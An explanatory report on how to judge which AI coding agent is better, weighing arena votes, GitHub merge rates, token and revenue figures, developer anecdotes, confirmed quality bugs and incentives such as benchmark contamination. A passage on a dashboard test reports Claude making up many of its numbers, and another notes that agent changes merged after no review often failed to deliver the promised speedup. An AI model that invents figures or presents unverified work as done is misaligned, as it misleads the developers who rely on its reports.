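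A good-looking page can also hide bad code. The suggested requests on Arena's home page include a landing page, a browser game and "a beautiful online shop". A voter can click through the shop and see whether the basket works. Few will check whether a stranger could read the customers' orders or what happens when two people buy the last item at once, and no voter has to add a feature six months later. The suggested requests are also for new projects, while much professional programming involves changing existing code.

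*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such boards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models do long and consequential work. That is too harsh for WebDev, where a broken app is hard to pass off as a working one, but it describes the text board better. In November, Claude Opus 4.6 was nine months old and had fallen far down Epoch AI's general index, yet it had the same rating on the text board as Fable 5.2. Most people's questions are probably too easy to show the difference between the two models.

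Votes can also come from people who want to influence the result. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that users can easily work out which model wrote an answer and vote for their favourite. Arena limits votes from each internet address and tries to detect bots, but Singh and colleagues did not test how well these measures work.

Copilot Arena, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, moved the vote into the programmer's own editor, where people choose between two suggestions for code they are already writing. CMU's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real World LLM Coding Abilities* reported that DeepSeek models and Claude Sonnet led, and that the ranking differed from those on benchmarks of small, self-contained problems. These voters know the software they are working on and have to work with the code they accept, but they choose before anyone has reviewed the code or found its bugs.

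## What merged code, market share and surveys show

Most of the code that models write for benchmarks and voting sites is thrown away, but on GitHub developers leave a public record of which AI-written changes they kept. Other figures measure how many people use each coding agent, how much text it processes and how much it earns. All of this evidence has the advantage of coming from real work. But people chose their own agents and tasks, so a high number may reflect who uses an agent, and for what, more than how good it is.

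### How often developers merge each agent's work

Agents usually deliver their work on GitHub as a pull request, which someone then merges into the project or closes. The merge rate is the share of pull requests that are merged. Most studies use AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests, and *AIDev* (2026) describes a later release with 932,791. Researchers tend to use a smaller set of 33,596 that five agents opened in fairly popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025.

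*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) gives the number of merges for that whole set. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers only 7,156 closed pull requests, each with a comment from someone other than its creator. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) follows AIDev's Python projects until November 2025 and adjusts for differences between projects. The newest rates come from Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a tracker of public GitHub in 2026.

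| Agent | All in the smaller AIDev set (Kraishan) | Only those with outside comment (Pinna and colleagues) | Python projects, adjusted (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) | Public GitHub, 2026 (Amplifying) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.5% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% | 84.3% | 91.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 43.0% | 61.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 59.6% | 80.5% |

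Codex leads the first two columns and Claude Code the last two. Claude Code leads the third column only after an adjustment. Before it, developers had merged 5,451 of Codex's 6,057 pull requests (90%) and 166 of Claude Code's 219 (76%). The adjustment gives each project its own baseline, so a merge counts for less in a project that accepts nearly everything. Claude Code's adjusted lead was not statistically significant because it had so few pull requests.

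A study without such an adjustment can look much more certain than it should. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that Codex beat Cursor with a p-value that has 62 zeros after the decimal point. That rules out luck, but the difference could still come from how people used the two products.

### Who opens the request, and who accepts it

People do use the agents differently, starting with when a pull request is opened. LogicStar, which runs its own tracker of agents' pull requests, points out that Copilot opens a draft before anyone has approved the work, while Codex opens a request only after a person approves it. If each agent makes 100 changes and 60 are good, Copilot opens all 100 and has a merge rate of 60%. Codex's users first discard 30 of the bad changes, so its rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%. LogicStar rightly warns against treating such rates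 as a measure of quality.

The person who merges an agent's work is often the person who asked for it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 agent-written changes meant to make software faster. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code work through the developer's own account, and that same developer merged most of the changes that were accepted (81% for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code). Copilot and Devin have bot accounts, so somebody else has to accept their work. Developers merged 73% of the closed changes from both Codex and Claude Code, 50% from Copilot, 42% from Cursor and 30% from Devin. Self-merging can't explain all of these differences, because Cursor's rate was lower than Copilot's.

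These merges often involve little or no review. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that developers had merged more than half of the accepted pull requests in the smaller AIDev set within six minutes. Amplifying's *Claude Code* page reports that 91.4% of the agent's pull requests between 31 August and 25 October 2026 were merged, and that 96.3% of those had no recorded review. The merge rate mostly shows that Claude Code's users were satisfied enough to keep the work or did not check it closely.

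Acceptance rates also depend on the task. In Pinna and colleagues' data, developers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. New features made up more than half of Claude Code's pull requests, which lowers its overall rate. When the researchers compared agents on one kind of task at a time, only six of 64 comparisons were statistically significant. Devin had the lower rate in four of them and Copilot in the other two. There were no significant differences among Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Claude Code had the highest rate on documentation, 92.3%, but that works out at about 12 accepted changes out of 13.

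A few busy projects can also make up much of an agent's record. Two projects supplied 121 of the 408 closed Codex changes that Qi and colleagues studied. Russo estimates that differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open, after allowing for the agent and the size and type of the change. Rejection rates also varied more between projects for agents than for human programmers working on the same projects.

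Finally, the method researchers use to identify which agent wrote the code can decide which agent appears to dominate. The first AIDev release contained 411,621 pull requests from Codex and 1,509 from Claude Code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) instead looked for agents' signatures on commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request. It found 850,157 commits from Claude Code and 843 from Codex. The ratio is about 270 to one in Codex's favour in the first count and about 1,000 to one in Claude Code's favour in the second, a reversal that the different periods and units hardly explain. Claude Code signs its commits by default, while researchers typically recognise Codex by the name of the branch, the separate copy of the code on which it worked, so neither count is a sound basis for estimating market share.

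### What a merge shows about the code

An agent that earns a high merge rate still might not write better code. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying sound files, merged a Codex change four minutes after opening it. The change was supposed to store some calculations so that zooming wouldn't repeat them. According to Qi and colleagues, the new code never set a value it needed to do this, so the program kept repeating the calculations.

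That case was not isolated. Qi and colleagues ran software before and after each of 30 merged changes to see whether it had become faster. Eighteen changes delivered the promised improvement, three delivered less than promised, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The researchers chose changes that were practical to rerun, so their results don't estimate the success rate for all agents' work, but they are a good reason not to equate merging with success.

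Kraishan's revert rates, the shares of merged pull requests that developers later undid, probably include many reverts of other changes. The reported rates within 90 days were 6.1% for Codex, 10.5% for Claude Code and 14.5% for Devin, compared with 11.5% for humans. The method looked for any later commit that resembled a revert and touched the file the pull request had changed most. In a busy file, that commit may have undone somebody else's work. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, counted a revert only if it named the pull request, and found 18 among roughly 15,000 pull requests, or about one in 800. The projects and time limits were different, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

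Most of this evidence is also old. The smaller AIDev set ends in July 2025, before any of the models now being compared existed. It records the product but not the model, so "Claude Code" covers whichever Claude models people were using at the time.

### Users and revenue

Companies often announce how many people use their products. OpenAI said in June that Codex had passed 5 million weekly users, and the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported about 20 million by late August in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？*. These counts include people who don't write software. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) put office workers at roughly a fifth of Codex users in June and said their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. OpenAI then moved Codex into ChatGPT, next to an agent for general office work. TMTPost notes that the August figure, which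 CNBC reported from internal data, covered both coding and office agents.

Anthropic hasn't published an equivalent count of active users for Claude Code. Instead, it says that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Each company has chosen a flattering number, and a count of users can't be compared with average hours of use.

Revenue estimates rely on assumptions. TMTPost cites the data firm TickerTrends, which put Claude Code's annualised revenue at $15.1 billion on 10 August, up 5.2% in four weeks, and Codex's at $8.8 billion, up 20.8%. OpenAI doesn't publish Codex's revenue, so TickerTrends estimated what OpenAI earns from businesses and assumed that Codex brings in 45% of it. If the true share were 30%, Codex's revenue would be $5.9 billion. Codex's growth rate is even less informative, because with the share fixed at 45%, it is just the growth rate of OpenAI's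 estimated business revenue as a whole.

Card payments record real transactions. Brown's *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO* reports figures from Ramp, which issues company cards, of 34% for Anthropic and 32% for OpenAI. Brown calls the first a share of spending and the second a share of subscriptions, so they may not be comparable. Both figures also cover everything the two companies sell, not only coding.

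Payments can also be a poor guide to usage, because many developers pay a flat monthly fee. *State of AI coding spend*, an analysis of about 800 developers, found that roughly half used at least $1,000 worth of computation a month at pay-per-token prices. Most of these heavy users paid $100 to $200.

### The CostHawk figures

CostHawk, a service that tracks token use, publishes a ranking of developers who use Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. *Codex500万用户福利被怼“作秀”，Claude Code 吃掉近九成Token，OpenAI 抢用户败在“小气”上？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reported the totals for 100 heavy users on 1 June. Claude Code had used 369.7 billion tokens (88.9%) and Codex 46.2 billion (11.1%). Cursor's share was close to zero.

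These developers may not have given Claude Code eight times as much work, because it can use more tokens than Codex for the same job. The same article describes a developer who gave both agents an identical task, connecting a program to the design tool Figma. Claude Code used about 235,000 tokens, a little over three times Codex's 72,000 or so.

If Claude Code needs three times as many tokens as Codex for every task, its share of the tasks is smaller than its share of the tokens. Claude Code's 88.9% of the tokens would complete as many tasks as 29.6% would in Codex, which used the other 11.1%. Claude Code would therefore have done 29.6 / (29.6 + 11.1) of the tasks, or about 73%.

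This calculation assumes that the ratio holds for all of the developers' work and that they gave both agents jobs of similar size. The ratio comes from one job by one person, so 73% is an illustration, not a corrected figure. The two agents would have done equal amounts of work only if Claude Code used eight times as many tokens per task as the other agent. Claude Code probably did more of this group's work, but token counts can't show how much more.

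The group itself is a bigger problem. CostHawk's *Anonymized AI Tools Leaderboard* ranks people by the number of tokens they use, so people whose agent needs more tokens for the same work rank higher. One person had used about 52.5 billion tokens, more than all Codex use combined. If all of those tokens were used in Claude Code, moving them to Codex would have cut Claude Code's share from 89% to 76%.

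The gap between Claude Code and Codex is smaller when measured by number of users. Of the 100 developers, 96 used Claude Code, 43 used Codex, and 40 used both. Most Codex users had therefore not left Claude Code, which a share of tokens or revenue wouldn't show.

Tokens are an odd measure of work. According to *State of AI coding spend*, almost 95% of the tokens in its data came from agents rereading text they had already processed, and only 0.2% came from writing new text. People can also inflate the total on purpose. SemiAnalysis describes an internal ranking at Meta in which employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by leaving agents to do research for hours.

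### What developers say they like

A survey question about which agent developers used last week measures how widely each agent is used, and a question about which one they love measures satisfaction. Developers can answer both without having compared two agents on the same work.

Brown reports that Claude Code had a 46% "most-loved" rating in a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software. Brown doesn't give the number of respondents, how JetBrains found them or what it asked. The ranking can depend on whether the percentages are of all developers or only of those who have used each agent. Suppose 60 developers in 100 have used agent A and 20 have used agent B, and 30 name A as their favourite and 15 name B. A leads by 30% to 15% among all developers, but B leads by 75% to 50% among those who have used each agent. The 46% could be either kind of figure, so it is decent evidence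 that Claude Code has many admirers but weak evidence that it beats Codex.

A survey about how people use an agent can be more helpful than one about how they feel. Hua cites Anthropic's survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Respondents mostly gave it tasks that were easy to check and in which a mistake would do little harm. Employees of an AI company are hardly typical, but if other developers do the same, many may seldom give an agent the kind of problem that would reveal differences between the best models.

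### Why people use what they use

People also choose agents for reasons unrelated to code quality, and usage limits are a common one. Claude's subscriptions cost $20, $100 or $200 a month, and each has limits that reset every five hours and every week. Huxiu quotes developers who moved to Codex mainly because they kept reaching these limits, including one who thought Claude was better at understanding what he wanted. Temporary offers of extra use, like the one OpenAI was running for Codex that spring, can also lead people to switch.

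Other developers stay with the model they have because switching takes work. The same developer had to rewrite the plug-ins he had built for Claude. TMTPost cites data from Weave, which tracks more than 200 companies, showing that the cost of Claude Code per user more than doubled in the first half of 2026 while the number of active users tripled. Developers may have found it worth the money, or they may have got used to it while their employers paid.

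Missing features can keep people from using a good model. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (April 2026), Kan, Nanos and Kruse complained that engineers at their firm, SemiAnalysis, could move a Claude Code session from laptop to phone but couldn't do the same with Codex. They thought OpenAI would have to add features faster to win users, even if its model was better.

### When the same people switch

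A change in what the same people use is better evidence than market share, because their skills, projects and habits stay roughly the same. Before GPT-5.5 came out in April, nearly all the engineers at SemiAnalysis used only Claude for coding, apart from some use of OpenAI's models through other products. Afterwards, most of them switched between Claude and Codex depending on the task. The new model is the most likely reason for the change. But this is one firm's account of its own staff, and OpenAI had given the firm early access.

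In June, a US government directive created conditions much closer to an experiment, because customers lost access to a model without choosing to give it up. The directive cut off every Claude Fable 5 customer on 12 June, three days after the model went on sale, and access didn't return until 1 July. Most users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the two groups. If the Fable users' merge rate dropped by two points during the suspension and the Opus users' dropped by one, losing Fable would account for only one point. Hua measured merges within seven days and averaged the periods when Fable was available, before and after the suspension.

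Access to Fable raised the merge rate by 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also looked at five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next in 2026. The merge rate of developers who upgraded fell by 0.9 points, which was also not a significant change, and they did not get significantly more pull requests merged per week.

The study also shows how a simple comparison of users can mislead. On seven days in July and August, developers merged a larger share of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8, the weaker model, than of those that named Fable 5. The gap was 2.6 percentage points, but it shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant when Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project.

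Hua suspects that benchmark gains made so little difference because developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. That is plausible, but the measure also had little room to improve. Fable's users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged before the model came out, so even a 100% merge rate would have added only about seven points. Fable was also named in 82% of their pull requests during its first three days but only 27% after it came back, so the later period is a weak test of the model.

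Self-merging is a problem here too. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, their own authors had merged 95%. A self-merge shows that the author considered the job finished, but not how long it took or whether a colleague would have accepted it. Hua acknowledges that if better models mainly make a difference when someone else reviews the code, the estimates are too low. Every model in the study was a Claude model, so the results can't show whether Claude Code or Codex is better.

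## Personal reports: what an anecdote can and cannot tell you

Developers who switch between Claude Code and Codex often write about why, and their accounts include details that a merge rate leaves out, such as what the agent misunderstood and how much of its work they had to check. But a developer can describe an experience honestly and still be wrong about what caused it.

### Three accounts of switching

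In April 2026, when engineers at SemiAnalysis began using Codex alongside Claude Code, Kan and colleagues described a direct test of the two. The firm had asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to build the same data dashboard, using an existing one as an example. Claude copied the example's home page and Codex did not, but Codex's data was much more accurate. Claude made up many of its numbers and put Nvidia's chips in charts meant for a different kind of chip. Some of the engineers now use Claude to plan and start new software, then switch to Codex for hard problems and bugs.

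A writer for the technology site Make Tech Easier gave up Claude Code mainly because of its usage limits. In one test, Claude Code used about four times as many tokens as Codex on a "similar" task, which uses up the limits of a $20 plan faster. The writer still thought Claude Code was strong on complex work.

Maio made a similar complaint about Claude Opus 4.7 in *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird*, saying that a heavy user could upgrade, keep working in the same way and run out of usage by Tuesday.

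Reasons based on usage limits and price are the easiest to check, but they go out of date quickly. Developers who moved to Codex in the spring for its generous limits might have been disappointed by August, when The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) quoted a paying user who was reaching the five-hour limit in less than an hour. The cost of using a model can also change while list prices stay the same. Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens differently from Opus 4.6, so the same text can take up to 35% more tokens and cost up to 35% more.

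It is hard to tell from an anecdote whether the model or the harness caused a difference. One SemiAnalysis engineer liked that Codex gathered a lot of information before changing any code, whereas Opus 4.7 often took a quick look and started editing. The models may differ in this way, but a harness's instructions or default effort setting could have the same effect. Maio points out that users don't experience the model and the harness separately. They can report which product they preferred, but they usually can't tell which part of it made the difference.

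### Why sincere reports mislead

Most personal reports cover only a few tasks, so chance has a large effect. A developer who tries each agent once can easily end up preferring the weaker one.

Many developers also try a rival only after their usual agent gets stuck, which favors whichever agent they try second. Suppose Claude Code and Codex each have a 40% chance of fixing a certain kind of bug on any attempt. A developer who takes Claude Code's failures to Codex will see Codex fix four in ten of them. A second attempt in Claude Code would have fixed just as many, but the developer never makes that attempt, so Codex looks better.

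Unlike voters on a blind arena, these developers know which company's model wrote each answer. Someone who expects Claude to be careful may excuse a mistake that would look careless from GPT. A developer who has used one agent for months has also learned how to phrase requests for it and may have written instruction files that suit it. A new agent can do worse at first only because the developer has less practice with it.

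Published reports are also a poor sample of users' experiences, because people who notice nothing unusual have little reason to post. Codex had 5 million weekly users in June. If one in 10,000 of them had posted about an unlucky week, there would have been about 500 complaints, even without any change to Codex.

### METR's test of self-perception

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR that tested, among other things, whether developers can judge how much AI helps them. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude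 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

The 19% comes from times the developers recorded themselves, so poor timekeeping doesn't explain their error. They did each task only once, so they had to guess how long it would have taken without AI, and they guessed wrong. Someone who switches from Claude Code to Codex also has to guess how long the same work would have taken with the other agent. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't measure how well people can compare two agents, but the difference between two good agents is probably smaller and therefore harder to notice.

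METR (2026) did not find the same slowdown in a larger trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

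METR has since tried other methods. METR (2026) used the January 2026 Claude Code records of seven of its technical staff to estimate that they finished the tasks they gave the agent 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, because people don't use the agent for all their work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. His estimate doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed, but he assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

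Self-reports are also much more positive now. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. At the median, they reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap may exist partly because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing. A researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but adds little to the project.

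The answers about the past are less convincing. Respondents typically estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. Most of them were not in the trial, and the two studies measured different things, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

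### Faults that users found first

People who can't measure an agent's average performance can still notice when it does something odd. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or less consistent. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that a bug had affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 since 5 August, and more of them from 29 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Two other bugs had damaged the output of several models.

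Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. In its full account of 17 September, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that makes a strange error and then corrects it can still pass a benchmark task, but the user still sees the error and waits for the correction. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, so they depended on users to send examples.

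Something similar happened in 2026. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that three product changes had caused problems.

| Dates (2026) | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
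| 26 March to 10 April | After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and probably used up limits faster |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited text between tool requests to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored 3% lower on one evaluation |

Anthropic had been looking into complaints since early March, but at first could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Most benchmarks would have missed them too. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so a tester who ran Claude in another harness would have found nothing wrong. Benchmark tasks also rarely sit idle for an hour before continuing.

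Several SemiAnalysis engineers independently noticed that Opus 4.6 was behaving differently. The firm probably ran its dashboard test during the same weeks, because its engineers had early access to GPT-5.5 then. If so, some of the mistakes they blamed on Claude may have come from faults in Claude Code. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, agreed that the complaints had a real basis but that the models were not to blame.

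OpenAI has had similar episodes. After users complained about Codex in autumn 2025, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had found several small faults but no large one that explained a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeatedly summarising long conversations made the model less accurate. Another bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in less than 0.25% of sessions. The company's usual product measures had not shown a problem. Its employees, like some of Anthropic's, had been using a different setup from customers, which helps explain why neither company noticed sooner.

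OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the programmer johnzfitch says he found in January 2026 that Codex had been deleting settings that some programs use to find their software libraries. Those programs then fell back on slower methods without showing an error. In his test, a calculation that should have taken about 0.24 seconds took 2.71. The fault had been in Codex since 1 October, and only certain setups triggered it. On 8 January he sent OpenAI the cause and a way to reproduce the fault, and the company merged a fix the next day.

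According to Editor J in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex acknowledged in May that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours. OpenAI has also confirmed that its fraud checks wrongly restricted certain accounts, which caused some of the complaints about fast-draining Codex limits. It described the effect as limited, so this doesn't explain every such complaint.

### Complaints without confirmation

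A confirmed fault doesn't prove everything that users suspected at the time. Many accused Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude to save computing power. Anthropic has repeatedly denied this, and nothing in its two accounts supports the accusation. But it did deliberately lower Claude Code's default effort in March, partly to reduce delays, and its own tests had shown that this slightly reduced intelligence. Users who suspected a deliberate reduction were therefore partly right, but Anthropic told them about it within the product and didn't change the model itself.

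The most widely shared evidence for a secret downgrade was poor. In April, BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reported that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one extra invented answer. The faults that Anthropic later confirmed don't support the claim either if the retest took place shortly before Okoth's article of 13 April, because Anthropic had already fixed two of them and had not yet introduced the third.

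Okoth also mentions an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions that is harder to dismiss. It found that by late February the model's reasoning had become about 67% shallower and the number of files it read per edit had dropped from 6.6 to 2.0. Anthropic's first confirmed change came later, in March. The analysis may have picked up a different change, such as the new controls that let Opus 4.6 adjust its own reasoning, or the mix of tasks may have been different, and Anthropic's account does not settle what caused the drop.

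Complaints about Claude Fable 5.1 began almost immediately after its release on 1 September. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected them from the discussion site Hacker News within about a day, along with some replies defending the model. The AI Downside exists to document problems with AI, so its selection is not a fair sample. OpenAI's launch table two days later gave the complaints little support. Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower than Fable 5 on some coding benchmarks, but its gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was much larger than those losses.

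Some complaints are too vague to investigate. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several people say little more than that they have the same problem. One reports that Codex keeps hanging and asks whether there is an outage, while another finds it almost unusable for small tasks. These may be unrelated problems, so the number of replies shows that people are unhappy but not that they share a problem.

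### What makes a report informative

A single example can be enough to prove that a bug exists, so a person who reports one doesn't have to test a rival product. The report by johnzfitch was valuable because he identified the affected version, described the conditions that caused the problem and provided a test that others could run.

Someone who claims that one agent is better than another should describe the task and how they judged the result, and name the model version, harness and effort setting for each agent. Both agents should start from the same files with the same instructions. The report should also include the number of attempts and any failures, because three successes in three attempts are stronger evidence than three in ten.

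Kan and colleagues' dashboard test meets several of these conditions. They gave both agents the same job, named the models, described what each got wrong and disclosed their early access to GPT-5.5. But they didn't give the effort settings or report repeating the test, and they used Opus 4.6 although Opus 4.7 was already available. Their account is a good source of things to check in one's own work, such as whether Codex follows instructions too literally, but it is much weaker evidence about which model is better overall. The short endorsements on companies' launch pages usually give even less detail that a reader could verify.

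Authors should also disclose any ties to the companies, including payment for posts and free access. Willison noted that in February and March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered maintainers of popular open-source projects six free months of a plan that normally costs $200 a month. A maintainer who accepts can still write an honest review, but may never hit the limits that drove the Make Tech Easier writer away from Claude Code.

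## What sellers, testers and reviewers stand to gain

The companies that sell coding models want customers and investors, and most of the organisations that test the models sell something too. Reviewers may get free plans and early access, which is a reason to read their reviews with some care. These incentives influence which scores the public sees, though they don't make any score false.

### Why silence can be bad news

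In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that competition can push sellers to reveal even unflattering facts. Suppose three companies run the same coding test and their models score 90, 60 and 30. The companies can't lie about their scores but can keep them secret. Buyers know the three scores but not which company got which, and they pay more for a model they expect to be better.

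Suppose three companies have models that score 90, 60 and 30, and buyers know these scores but not which company has which. If all three stay silent, buyers treat each model as a 60, the average. The company with the 90 therefore does better by publishing its score. Buyers then treat each of the other two models as a 45, the average of 60 and 30, so the company with the 60 publishes too. Buyers can now work out that the last company scored 30, so no company gains by hiding its score.

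This only works if buyers know that every company has a result. Suppose instead that each company's model is equally likely to score 90, 60 or 30, and that there is only an even chance the company ran the test. If companies that scored 30 keep quiet and those that scored higher publish, three in four silent companies never ran the test and one in four scored 30. Buyers should then treat silence as a score of 52.5, the average for silent companies. A company with a 60 still gains by publishing, but one with a 30 gains by staying quiet. Buyers therefore underrate the companies that never ran the test, whose models would score 60 on average.

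Coding models are much closer to the second case. A company can choose among many benchmarks, versions, harnesses and effort settings, and its launch table doesn't list the runs it left out. Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing result was bad or the test was never run. Outside testers help because they run every model through the same tests, so a company can't gain by withholding its own score. That makes their work useful even when it only confirms what the company reported.

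### Training for the test

A company can also raise its score by training for the benchmark. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study this as a Stackelberg game, in which a benchmark designer first decides how to test models whose underlying quality nobody can observe directly. Competing companies then decide how much to spend on improvements that help mainly on that benchmark. Such spending, known in industry slang as "benchmaxxing", doesn't require cheating, since a company can train its model on similar tasks without seeing the real ones.

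Suppose two models would score 70 and 68 without training for the test, and that such training adds five points. If only the weaker model gets it, that model wins by 73 to 70. If both get it, the stronger one wins by 75 to 73, so both companies have spent money and the gap is still two points. Yet neither can safely stop, because its model would then score five points lower while its rival's score stayed the same.

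Training on the actual test questions is a more serious matter. An appendix to *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English language models, sets out a simple game in which each company chooses how far to do this. Its level of contamination, c, runs from 0 to 1. Put together, the parts of the game give each company this payoff:

payoff = m(c − c̄) − (γ + αc) − βp(c)

The first term is the gain from being more contaminated than rivals, whose average level is c̄. The second is the loss from contamination, which is a fixed amount γ plus an amount that grows with c because training for benchmarks can make a model worse at other things. The third is the penalty for getting caught, β, times the chance of getting caught, p(c).

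With m = 10, γ = 1, α = 2 and β = 20, a contamination level of 0.5 gains the company 5 points over its clean position and loses it 2, leaving 3. Contamination is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 15%. Rivals' behaviour doesn't affect this decision, because c̄ lowers the company's payoff by the same amount whatever it does. But if every company chooses 0.5, the relative gain disappears and they are all left with the losses. The model is crude, and *Gaperon* acknowledges that the straight-line gain doesn't match its own experiments at high levels of contamination. Still, the model gives a good reason to value audits like OpenAI's, which raise the chance of getting caught.

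A ranking based on several benchmarks can still be rigged. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate, and calculates how many datasets a company would have to train on to put its model first. That number can be low for a small index. In November, Claude Code led Codex by five points on Artificial Analysis' coding index, which averages three benchmarks, so OpenAI could have closed the gap by gaining about 15 points on any one of them.

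A company can enter several copies of the same model on a voting site and hope that one ranks high by luck. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each extra copy to a lottery ticket. Its analysis covers publicly released models, so it applies even without the private entries that Singh and colleagues criticised. The leading models are close enough for luck to affect their ranks. When the paper was written, Arena's top model won only 58% of its contests against the model in 20th place.

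Hays and colleagues propose that each company also rank its own models. If the votes contradict the company's order, the models concerned all get the lowest of their scores. Singh and colleagues' two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069. Under this rule, if Cohere had ranked the first copy higher, both would have received 1052. If it had ranked the second higher, that copy would have kept its 1069. Either way, Cohere's best score would be that of the copy it ranked higher, so the other copy would add nothing. Hays and colleagues prove that any remaining advantage from extra copies has an upper limit, which halves each time the number of votes quadruples.

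Competition for rankings doesn't have to make all the models alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which companies divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding, and care about how often they beat rivals. In an example with two companies and two skills, each company gets four times as much as its rival from investing in one of the skills, and each can do best by putting all its money into its stronger skill. In data from Arena and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Raman and colleagues found that companies improved most where they lagged but kept some of their particular strengths. This fits the results from November, when OpenAI's best model did better on some broad tests than on software engineering.

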